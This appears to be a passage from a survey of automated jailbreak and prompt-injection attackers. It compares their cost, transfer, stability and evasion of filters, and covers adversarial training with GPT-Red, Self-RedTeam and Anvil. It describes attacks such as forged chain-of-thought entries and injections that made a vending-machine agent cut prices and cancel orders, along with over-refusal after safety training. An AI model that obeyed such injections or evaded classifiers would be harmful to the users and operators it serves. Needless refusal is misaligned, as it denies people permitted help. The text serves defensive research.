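| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
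| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The search could make many more attempts, but it usually needed far fewer than 800. Its advantage probably comes mostly from adapting to the target's replies, since sending the same template 13 times would tend to produce similar results.

The 96% on Meta-SecAlign-70B is also much higher than the 21.88% that AutoInject, a reinforcement learning attack, achieved against the same model. But the figures come from separate papers, and AutoInject was tested on some of the hardest tasks in AgentDojo, so the gap doesn't show that search is better.

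The researchers also compared the search with more than 500 people who entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know whether a defence was present. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the search and the contestants had attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded on each.

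The 100% figure combines the best efforts of many people, while the search ran once on each combination. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. The researchers think the search would have done considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot between runs. The contest shows that a large group of motivated people can find weaknesses that a single automated run misses. It involved only prompt injections and a search attack, so it doesn't compare people with a learned jailbreak attacker.

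### Cost

Security Cube counted the tokens used by both the target and any helper models in attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column divides each attack's tokens by its success rate on that model, which gives a rough number of tokens per success.

| Attack | Tokens per request | Seconds per request | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker | 889 | 15 | 57.5% | 1,500 |
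| ReNeLLM | 5,682 | 48 | 66.0% | 8,600 |
| GPTFuzzer | 15,959 | 121 | 23.0% | 69,400 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 57,205 | 428 | 40.0% | 143,000 |
| PAIR | 74,162 | 112 | 37.0% | 200,400 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 444,005 | 668 | 97.0% | 457,700 |

The template costs by far the least per success. LLM-Adaptive costs about 300 times as much, but it succeeds on many requests where the template fails. AutoDAN-Turbo used 23% fewer tokens than PAIR, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' suggestion that its library saves tokens. They call it more efficient than PAIR, but it took nearly four times as long.

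Building the library can take days, but the resources it requires are not listed separately. For attackers with trained weights, the figures come from separate papers that use other units, such as Slingshot's 156 GPU-hours. Whether such an attacker needs fewer resources per request than PAIR depends mostly on how many requests the training is spread over.

### Transfer

To measure transfer, Xu and colleagues created prompts against four models and sent the same prompts to three others. LLM-Adaptive's prompts succeeded on 43.4% of attempts and ReNeLLM's on 32.3%. AutoDAN-Turbo's 30.0% was close to PAIR's 28.4%, so its strategy library didn't make the prompts transfer much better. The template attacks did worse, with 18.0% for CodeAttacker and 7.8% for GPTFuzzer.

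They also calculated a transfer ratio, which is success on the new model divided by success on the original one. PAIR's average ratio was 1.34, so its prompts tended to work better on models they weren't written for. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the original model is more capable or better defended than the new one. A prompt that fails against the stronger model may still work on the weaker one. RLbreaker's results fit this explanation, since training on Llama 2 transferred well to Vicuna but not the other way round.

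The ratio can mislead, however, because an attack that does badly on the original model gets a high ratio from even modest success elsewhere. DrAttack had the highest ratio, 2.62, but its prompts succeeded on only 11.4% of transfer attempts.

Suffixes found by search transfer to other models less reliably than early results suggested. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy optimised GCG suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested them on 13 open models. They used Llama Guard to measure how much each suffix increased the rate of harmful answers. Some suffixes worked on other models that had been fine-tuned without preference training. The average increase was close to zero on the six models with preference training, which came from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families.

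Even within the Llama 2 family, suffixes optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Optimising directly on the larger version raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. Two other search attacks, AutoDAN and BEAST, also transferred poorly.

Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original GCG experiment and got similar results on the models both studies tested, so the disagreement seems to come from the choice of models rather than from a mistake in either study. Their main tests used only 25 requests, but these were the same ones they had used to optimise the suffixes, which should have made success easier. Their results also make LLM-Adaptive's strong transfer look like weaker evidence for suffixes, since its handwritten template may account for much of that transfer.

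Some trained attackers, such as AdvPrompter and CoFiBreak, transferred well to certain commercial models in their developers' tests. But no shared benchmark includes them alongside ReNeLLM or LLM-Adaptive, so those results don't show that learned attacks generally transfer better than search or templates.

### Stability

An attack may succeed on a request in one attempt and fail in another, because the attacker, the target or both involve randomness. Xu and colleagues measured this variation by generating ten prompts for each of 12 questions and calculating the standard deviation of the results. LLM-Adaptive had the lowest average standard deviation, 0.03, followed by CodeAttacker with 0.06. AutoDAN-Turbo had 0.12, PAIR 0.31 and ReNeLLM 0.44.

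These numbers suggest that fixed patterns give more consistent results than prompts a language model rewrites each time, but they don't measure how often an attack succeeds. An attack that always fails has a standard deviation of zero, just like one that always succeeds. DrAttack scored the same 0.12 as AutoDAN-Turbo, although it was one of the least successful attacks in the benchmark. AutoDAN-Turbo had a standard deviation of zero on nine of the 12 questions, and the published scores don't show whether it succeeded or failed on them.

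For attackers with trained weights, the relevant evidence comes from separate papers and mostly concerns how much results can vary when the same attacker is trained again. The novelty-bonus attacker in OpenAI's experiments showed such large variation. Security Cube's measure covers repeated attacks, not repeated training.

### Ease of blocking

Xu and colleagues measured a defence by the share of an attack's successes that it prevents:

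(success without the defence − success with it) / success without the defence

The table compares Llama Guard with Hidden State Guard, a classifier that examines the target's internal activations. The targets are Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Llama Guard, Mistral | Llama Guard, Llama-3 | Hidden State Guard, Mistral | Hidden State Guard, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
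| GPTFuzzer | 98% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| CodeAttacker | 96% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| ReNeLLM | 59% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 31% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| PAIR | 25% | 0% | 96% | 97% |
| ActorBreaker | 21% | 52% | 32% | 46% |

Llama Guard stopped nearly all the attacks that use a fixed template but missed most of those from AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR. Both use a language model to write a fresh prompt, and AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library made little difference. For getting past the filter, how an attack writes its prompts seems to matter more than whether it learns. Learned attacks that write gibberish are also easy to block, as the ArrAttack paper reports for AmpleGCG.

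Readable text doesn't guarantee success against a defence. LIAR's suffixes read far more naturally than GCG's, but when Beetham and colleagues added an instruction reminding the model to answer safely, LIAR's success rate within 100 attempts fell from 97.1% to 59.6% on Vicuna-7B and from 79.8% to 32.7% on Vicuna-13B.

Hidden State Guard looks almost perfect against everything in the table except ActorBreaker's conversations, but Xu and colleagues ran the attacks with their published settings. A defence that stops an existing attack may fail against one adapted to it. For example, circuit breakers prevented 90% of AutoDAN-Turbo's successes on Llama-3 in Security Cube, and AmpleGCG-Plus, which had learned its suffixes from other models, also did very badly against them. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacker that used reinforcement learning directly against the same kind of defence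 succeeded every time.

Learning therefore helps most against a defence when the attacker can practise on it, but search can also adapt to a defence. When the search attack in that paper received the detectors' scores as feedback, it succeeded on 90% to 94% of tasks against three of the four detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With two of the detectors, the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks, 39% compared with 74% without a defence.

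### Reproducing published attacks

These comparisons depend on whether researchers have implemented the older attacks correctly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that reads a paper, writes the attack as a program and checks the program against the paper. The system reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Their success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, partly because differences above and below the published rates cancel out. The typical difference in either direction was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above.

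The procedure also favoured higher scores. If an attack fell more than ten points short of its published result, the agents tried to improve the program, but they didn't revise attacks that scored too high. Without these second attempts at six of the attacks, the average would have been roughly two points lower.

Access to the original code improved the agents' versions of five attacks. Programs based on the paper alone averaged 66.5%, compared with 86.3% when the agents could also read the code and 77.0% in the original papers. One attack gained 48.6 points. A researcher who rebuilds a rival method from its description can easily end up with a weak version, which makes the researcher's own attack look better than it is.

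Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The attacks are mostly templates, rewriting methods and searches, and the classification doesn't separate trained attackers from the rest. Attacks that adapt to the target's replies had the highest average success rate, at 60.3%. GPT-5.1 seemed to be an exception, since methods that simply sample several prompts succeeded on 50.9% of requests but adaptive methods succeeded on only 26.8%.

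That exception comes from a single paper. Only five of the 30 attacks are in the sampling group, and two of those are versions of one method, JAIL-CON. They succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests to GPT-5.1. The other three average 23.5%, slightly below the adaptive attacks.

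## Using learned attackers to harden models

In adversarial training, a developer adds jailbreaks that a red team has found to the model's training and rewards the model for resisting them. Learned attackers suit this method because they can supply new prompts throughout training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announces an attacker built for this purpose, argues that human red teams produce valuable attacks but can't match the volume and variety that training requires.

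### Training against the worst attack

Adversarial training is a minimax problem, in which the defender tries to minimise a loss that the attacker tries to maximise:

min over π_D, max over π_A, of E[−r(p, z)]

- π_A is the attacker, which writes the prompt p.
- π_D is the defender, the model being hardened, which writes the reply z.
- r(p, z) is a reward model's score for the exchange, from −1 to 1, where higher is better for the defender.

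The inner maximum is the damage from the worst prompts an attacker could write. Nobody can compute it exactly, so developers approximate it with the best attacker they have.

Training on a fixed set of attacks replaces the maximum over attacks with an average over a list. Suppose the developer of the model that refuses to discuss baking knows about the school play attack but not the shopping list attack. The success rates below are invented.

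| Defender's training | School play | Shopping list | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| School plays only | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| School plays, then only shopping lists | 25% | 2% | 25% |
| New attacks added, old ones kept | 3% | 3% | 3% |

After the first round of training, the success rate of attacks framed as school plays falls from 60% to 2%, but an attacker who can change the prompt still succeeds half the time. Renewing the attacks exposes the shopping-list attack. If the developer then trains the model only on the newest attack, it may partly lose its resistance to the old one, and the two sides can end up repeating earlier attacks and defences. New attacks help most when the attacker keeps exploring and the defender keeps training on earlier attacks too.

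AdvPrompter regained some of its success when it was retrained against models hardened with its attacks. The attacks used for hardening also need variety, because an attacker that produces only one style of prompt is little better than a fixed list. PIPETTE's tests on prompt injections supported the same conclusion.

### From alternating rounds to self-play

The early systems trained the attacker and target in turn. In MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming), which researchers at Meta introduced in 2023, the attacker wrote prompts, the target answered them, and reward models scored the answers. The attacker then trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target trained on its own safe and helpful answers. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe answers fell by up to 84.7%. SEAS, from 2024, also used rounds but trained the attacker on pairs of successful and failed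 prompts, and the target on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with the first of each pair marked as preferred.

Within each round, one side stands still. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that attackers trained this way overfit to defences that are already obsolete, while defenders are always behind the newest attack. Their method, Self-RedTeam, updates both sides at every training step. A single language model plays both roles:

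1. The model, as attacker, receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious while staying harmless.
2. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten prompt.
3. A classifier judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights using both roles' rewards.

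Each role reasons privately before it writes, and the other role sees only the final text. The game reward has one part for harm and one for appropriate refusal. If each part is worth 1 point (a value chosen here for illustration), the outcomes are:

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
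| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The last row rewards the attacker for tricking the defender into refusing harmless requests, so the defender gets practice at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The second row is less attractive because a careful partial answer to a harmful prompt gets a lower reward than a flat refusal, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages.

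Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender gradually converged on a few prompt patterns, while self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse. The self-play defender was also 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, than a defender trained on fixed attacks, though this relative figure doesn't show how many attacks still succeed. In Tava's experiments, training the defender delayed the attacker's collapse in diversity but didn't prevent it.

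### What the equilibrium guarantees

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which they count as safe. They assume that a plain refusal always scores exactly 0. The reasoning is short:

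1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0, so at equilibrium its average reward can't be lower than 0.
2. Suppose some prompt still drew a reply that scored below 0. The attacker could send only that prompt and push the defender's average below 0. The attacker would then gain by switching, so the pair wasn't at equilibrium.

This guarantee covers prompts the attacker never wrote in training, which no amount of testing could do, but it is much weaker than it may sound. The argument doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues accept that a perfect one may be unattainable. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, so a harmful reply that the reward model misses counts as a success for the defender. And if the defender's replies are partly random, the two steps above limit only the average score for each prompt, so an occasional reply can still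 be bad.

A useless defender that refuses every prompt also satisfies the theorem's guarantee, because it scores 0 everywhere. Liu and colleagues therefore add harmless requests to training, along with a penalty for refusing them and extra fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. They also reward the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request, and reward both roles for correct formatting. These additions are sensible, but they mean the game is no longer strictly zero-sum, so the theorem is better read as a motivation for the method than as a property of the trained model.

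### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to look for prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on July 15, 2026, is a much larger effort. OpenAI trained it with about as much compute as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a finished product, and calls that scale unprecedented for work done purely for safety.

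GPT-Red trains against many different defender models at once, and the defenders train too. Each simulated environment specifies what counts as a successful attack and what GPT-Red can control, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page, part of a file or the output of a tool. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, while the defenders must both resist the attack and complete their original task, so they can't earn the reward by doing nothing. Using many defenders probably makes it harder for GPT-Red to rely on one model's quirks, as RL-Hammer sometimes did.

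By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had finished training by then, so this stage was closer to training against a strong fixed opponent than to the simultaneous self-play that Liu and colleagues analyse. OpenAI had also used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training each production model since GPT-5.3.

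OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by rebuilding a test arena for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in outside content. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers on 13%. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts each side made, and if GPT-Red made more attempts per scenario, that could account for part of the gap.

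OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on two working agents. One was an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, getting it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attacks worked on the real agent as well as in the simulation, though an outside attacker may not have such a close copy to practise on. The other target was a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. On ten data-theft scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with instructions to attack, and used fewer tokens. This comparison separates the effect of GPT-Red's training from the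 effect of using a capable model.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks much better than earlier OpenAI models. An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* describes as a forged entry in the target's reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. In environments held out from training, it failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

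A rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts, so if successes were spread evenly, an attacker would need about 1,390 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one. The average doesn't show whether a few environments account for most of the successes, and it doesn't cover attacks GPT-Red can't write. According to gmagazine, OpenAI concedes that it still needs human testers for attacks spread over several messages or hidden in images.

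### Anvil, an agent that searches for jailbreaks

In February 2026, Anthropic set a similar goal for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. It wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that could match or beat the combined results of the hundreds of people who had taken part in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6, nearly three months early, after the company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) links the goal to the same headline result that Anthropic later published for a system called Anvil.

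Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 on Anthropic's November post about the system. Each session sends a request, reads the responses from the target and its classifiers, and adjusts the next request. Researchers can supply starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages.

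A trained attacker like GPT-Red stores what it has learned in its weights. Anvil instead relies on Claude's general reasoning, and within a session it learns only from what it has just tried, much as PAIR does. It becomes a learned attack when researchers give it strategies that worked before. For one set of tests, they gave it a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked. With the library, an evaluation took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the defences in the same order. 智东西 reports that Anvil's success generally rose with the capability of the Claude model behind it.

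The biological tests used eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied with them in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours. In one earlier bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more.

Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations of six cybersecurity tasks and four models, each within three and a half hours. Outside experts tried 22 of the combinations and reported success in 11. Anthropic disallowed nine of these because the experts had used a less protected model to write or run part of the attack. That rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker wouldn't follow it.

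The comparison is also uneven because Anvil has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which its predecessor lacked and outside testers probably lack too. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and its predecessor completed 75, so the tools and the other changes between the two systems made a considerable difference.

Anvil found fewer kinds of attack than people did. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attempts into 54 strategies, of which 30 were found by both, 18 only by people, and 6 only by Anvil. Anvil had a higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and the 6 that only it found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people found. So Anvil is better at making a strategy work, but a developer that used it without human testers would have missed a third of the strategies.

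### Robustness to other attackers

A model hardened against its developer's attacker may have learned to resist only that attacker. The 0.05% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol may reflect this, because OpenAI trained the model on injections from GPT-Red and then tested it with more injections from GPT-Red, though in new environments. Finding out how much of the robustness is general would require training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 Sol, and *The Attacker Moves Second* gives reason to expect that such an attacker would do better. The sixfold improvement is somewhat more reassuring, since OpenAI describes it as a result on a benchmark rather than against GPT-Red.

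Anthropic's data show how far apart fixed and adaptive tests can be. The company used Anvil to improve classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. 智东西 reports three measures:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
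| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The classifiers improved almost eightyfold on the fixed test, and an attack became about three times as expensive on the adaptive test. These numbers have different units and can't be compared directly, but a company that looked only at the fixed test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

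The last two rows are the best available answer to the objection, because the people behind that traffic weren't using Anvil. Extraction fell sharply on both models. Anthropic made other improvements in the same period and doesn't credit the whole drop to Anvil. The traffic may also have changed. Still, these rows provide evidence from outside attackers, which the GPT-Red results don't include.

Independent tests have still found weaknesses in hardened systems. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, developed an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking that relies only on whether the system blocked an input. It succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which human red teamers had fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that the two models resisted most of the attacks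 tested and blocked almost all static disguises, but that attacks which adapt to the target's replies accounted for most of the remaining successes. Hardening has evidently helped less against attackers who keep trying than against old attacks.

Developers can reduce the problem by having outside teams attack their systems. This helps mainly because those teams use different methods from the developer's. Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, early versions of its classifiers, and the two organizations found weaknesses before and after release.

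### Refusing too much

A model can also become harder to attack by refusing harmless requests or abandoning users' tasks. Self-RedTeam counters this by including harmless requests in training, and its private reasoning seems to help as well. Liu and colleagues report that training with private reasoning improved the score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts by 95.3% over training without it. OpenAI's defenders lose reward if they abandon the user's task. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on general abilities and on tasks it had designed to detect unnecessary refusals, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. It doesn't describe the refusal tasks, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

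A small experiment shows that a developer can easily lose the balance even while watching for it. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) took a copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B from which someone had removed the refusals, and asked GPT-6.1 Sol to make it safe again within 12 hours. The agent wrote its own training examples, fine-tuned the model, tested it on 338 questions and tried again. Skye and Eam then tested the chosen version on 337 questions the agent hadn't used, with three verdicts on each.

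| Version of Gemma | Harmful help | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 8 of 348 (2.3%) |
| Refusals removed | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 0 of 348 (0%) |
| Repaired by the agent | 1 of 663 (0.2%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

The repaired model gave less harmful help than Google's own release but refused three times as many harmless requests. Skye and Eam had ruled out any version that raised such refusals by more than five percentage points. The chosen version stayed within this limit on the development questions but exceeded it on the new ones. The experiment did not use an attacker, so it shows a risk of safety training in general. The risk applies particularly to adversarial training, because disguised harmful prompts look more like harmless ones as the attacker improves.

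### Whether to publish attackers

An attacker strong enough to harden a model can also be used to break one. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that GPT-5.6 benefits from the training without exposing GPT-Red's malicious skills to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous to share. The same concern would count against using Self-RedTeam's design in a product, because one set of weights learns both to attack and to defend, so releasing the defender also releases the attacker.

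The case against publishing an attacker's weights is that training is the expensive part, and a criminal who downloads the weights skips it. Published weights can't be recalled, and they would keep working against any system whose owner hasn't hardened it. GPT-Red broke nearly all of OpenAI's own models before GPT-5.6, and smaller companies' agents may well be easier to break.

The same facts also support publishing learned attackers. Few organisations can afford a training run on GPT-Red's scale, so the companies whose agents are most exposed are also the least able to build such an attacker. Secrecy also makes the developer's claims hard to check, because outsiders cannot reproduce the 84% or 0.05% figures. Similar tools are already public. Liu and colleagues released the code for Self-RedTeam, and Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with HackAgent, an open-source toolkit that runs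 an attacker model against a target, scores the replies and logs every attempt. Withholding another attacker of ordinary strength would therefore protect very little. Publishing such tools has also let people without access to a company's internal systems test its models.

That argument is much weaker for the strongest attackers, which by definition can do things the public tools can't. It also matters whether a design or a trained attacker's weights are published. 智东西 reports that when Anthropic switched on the normal safeguards for the Claude model inside Anvil, they blocked 97% of its red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Someone who copied Anvil's design would therefore need another model, probably a weaker one, and Anvil's results depend heavily on the model. Someone who had a trained attacker's weights would not need a separate model to generate the attacks.

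Developers and governments have mostly settled on publishing methods and results while keeping the attackers private. OpenAI published a description of Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks after reducing their success rate on its newest model to under 10%, and disclosed the vending machine's weaknesses while new safeguards were still in testing. UK AISI announced its own attack after working with companies on defences. Anthropic has drafted a scale with several partners for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could help people decide how much detail to release and when. Keeping the most capable attackers private seems the right default, provided that independent testers get access, because otherwise only the people who hardened a model can assess how well the hardening works.
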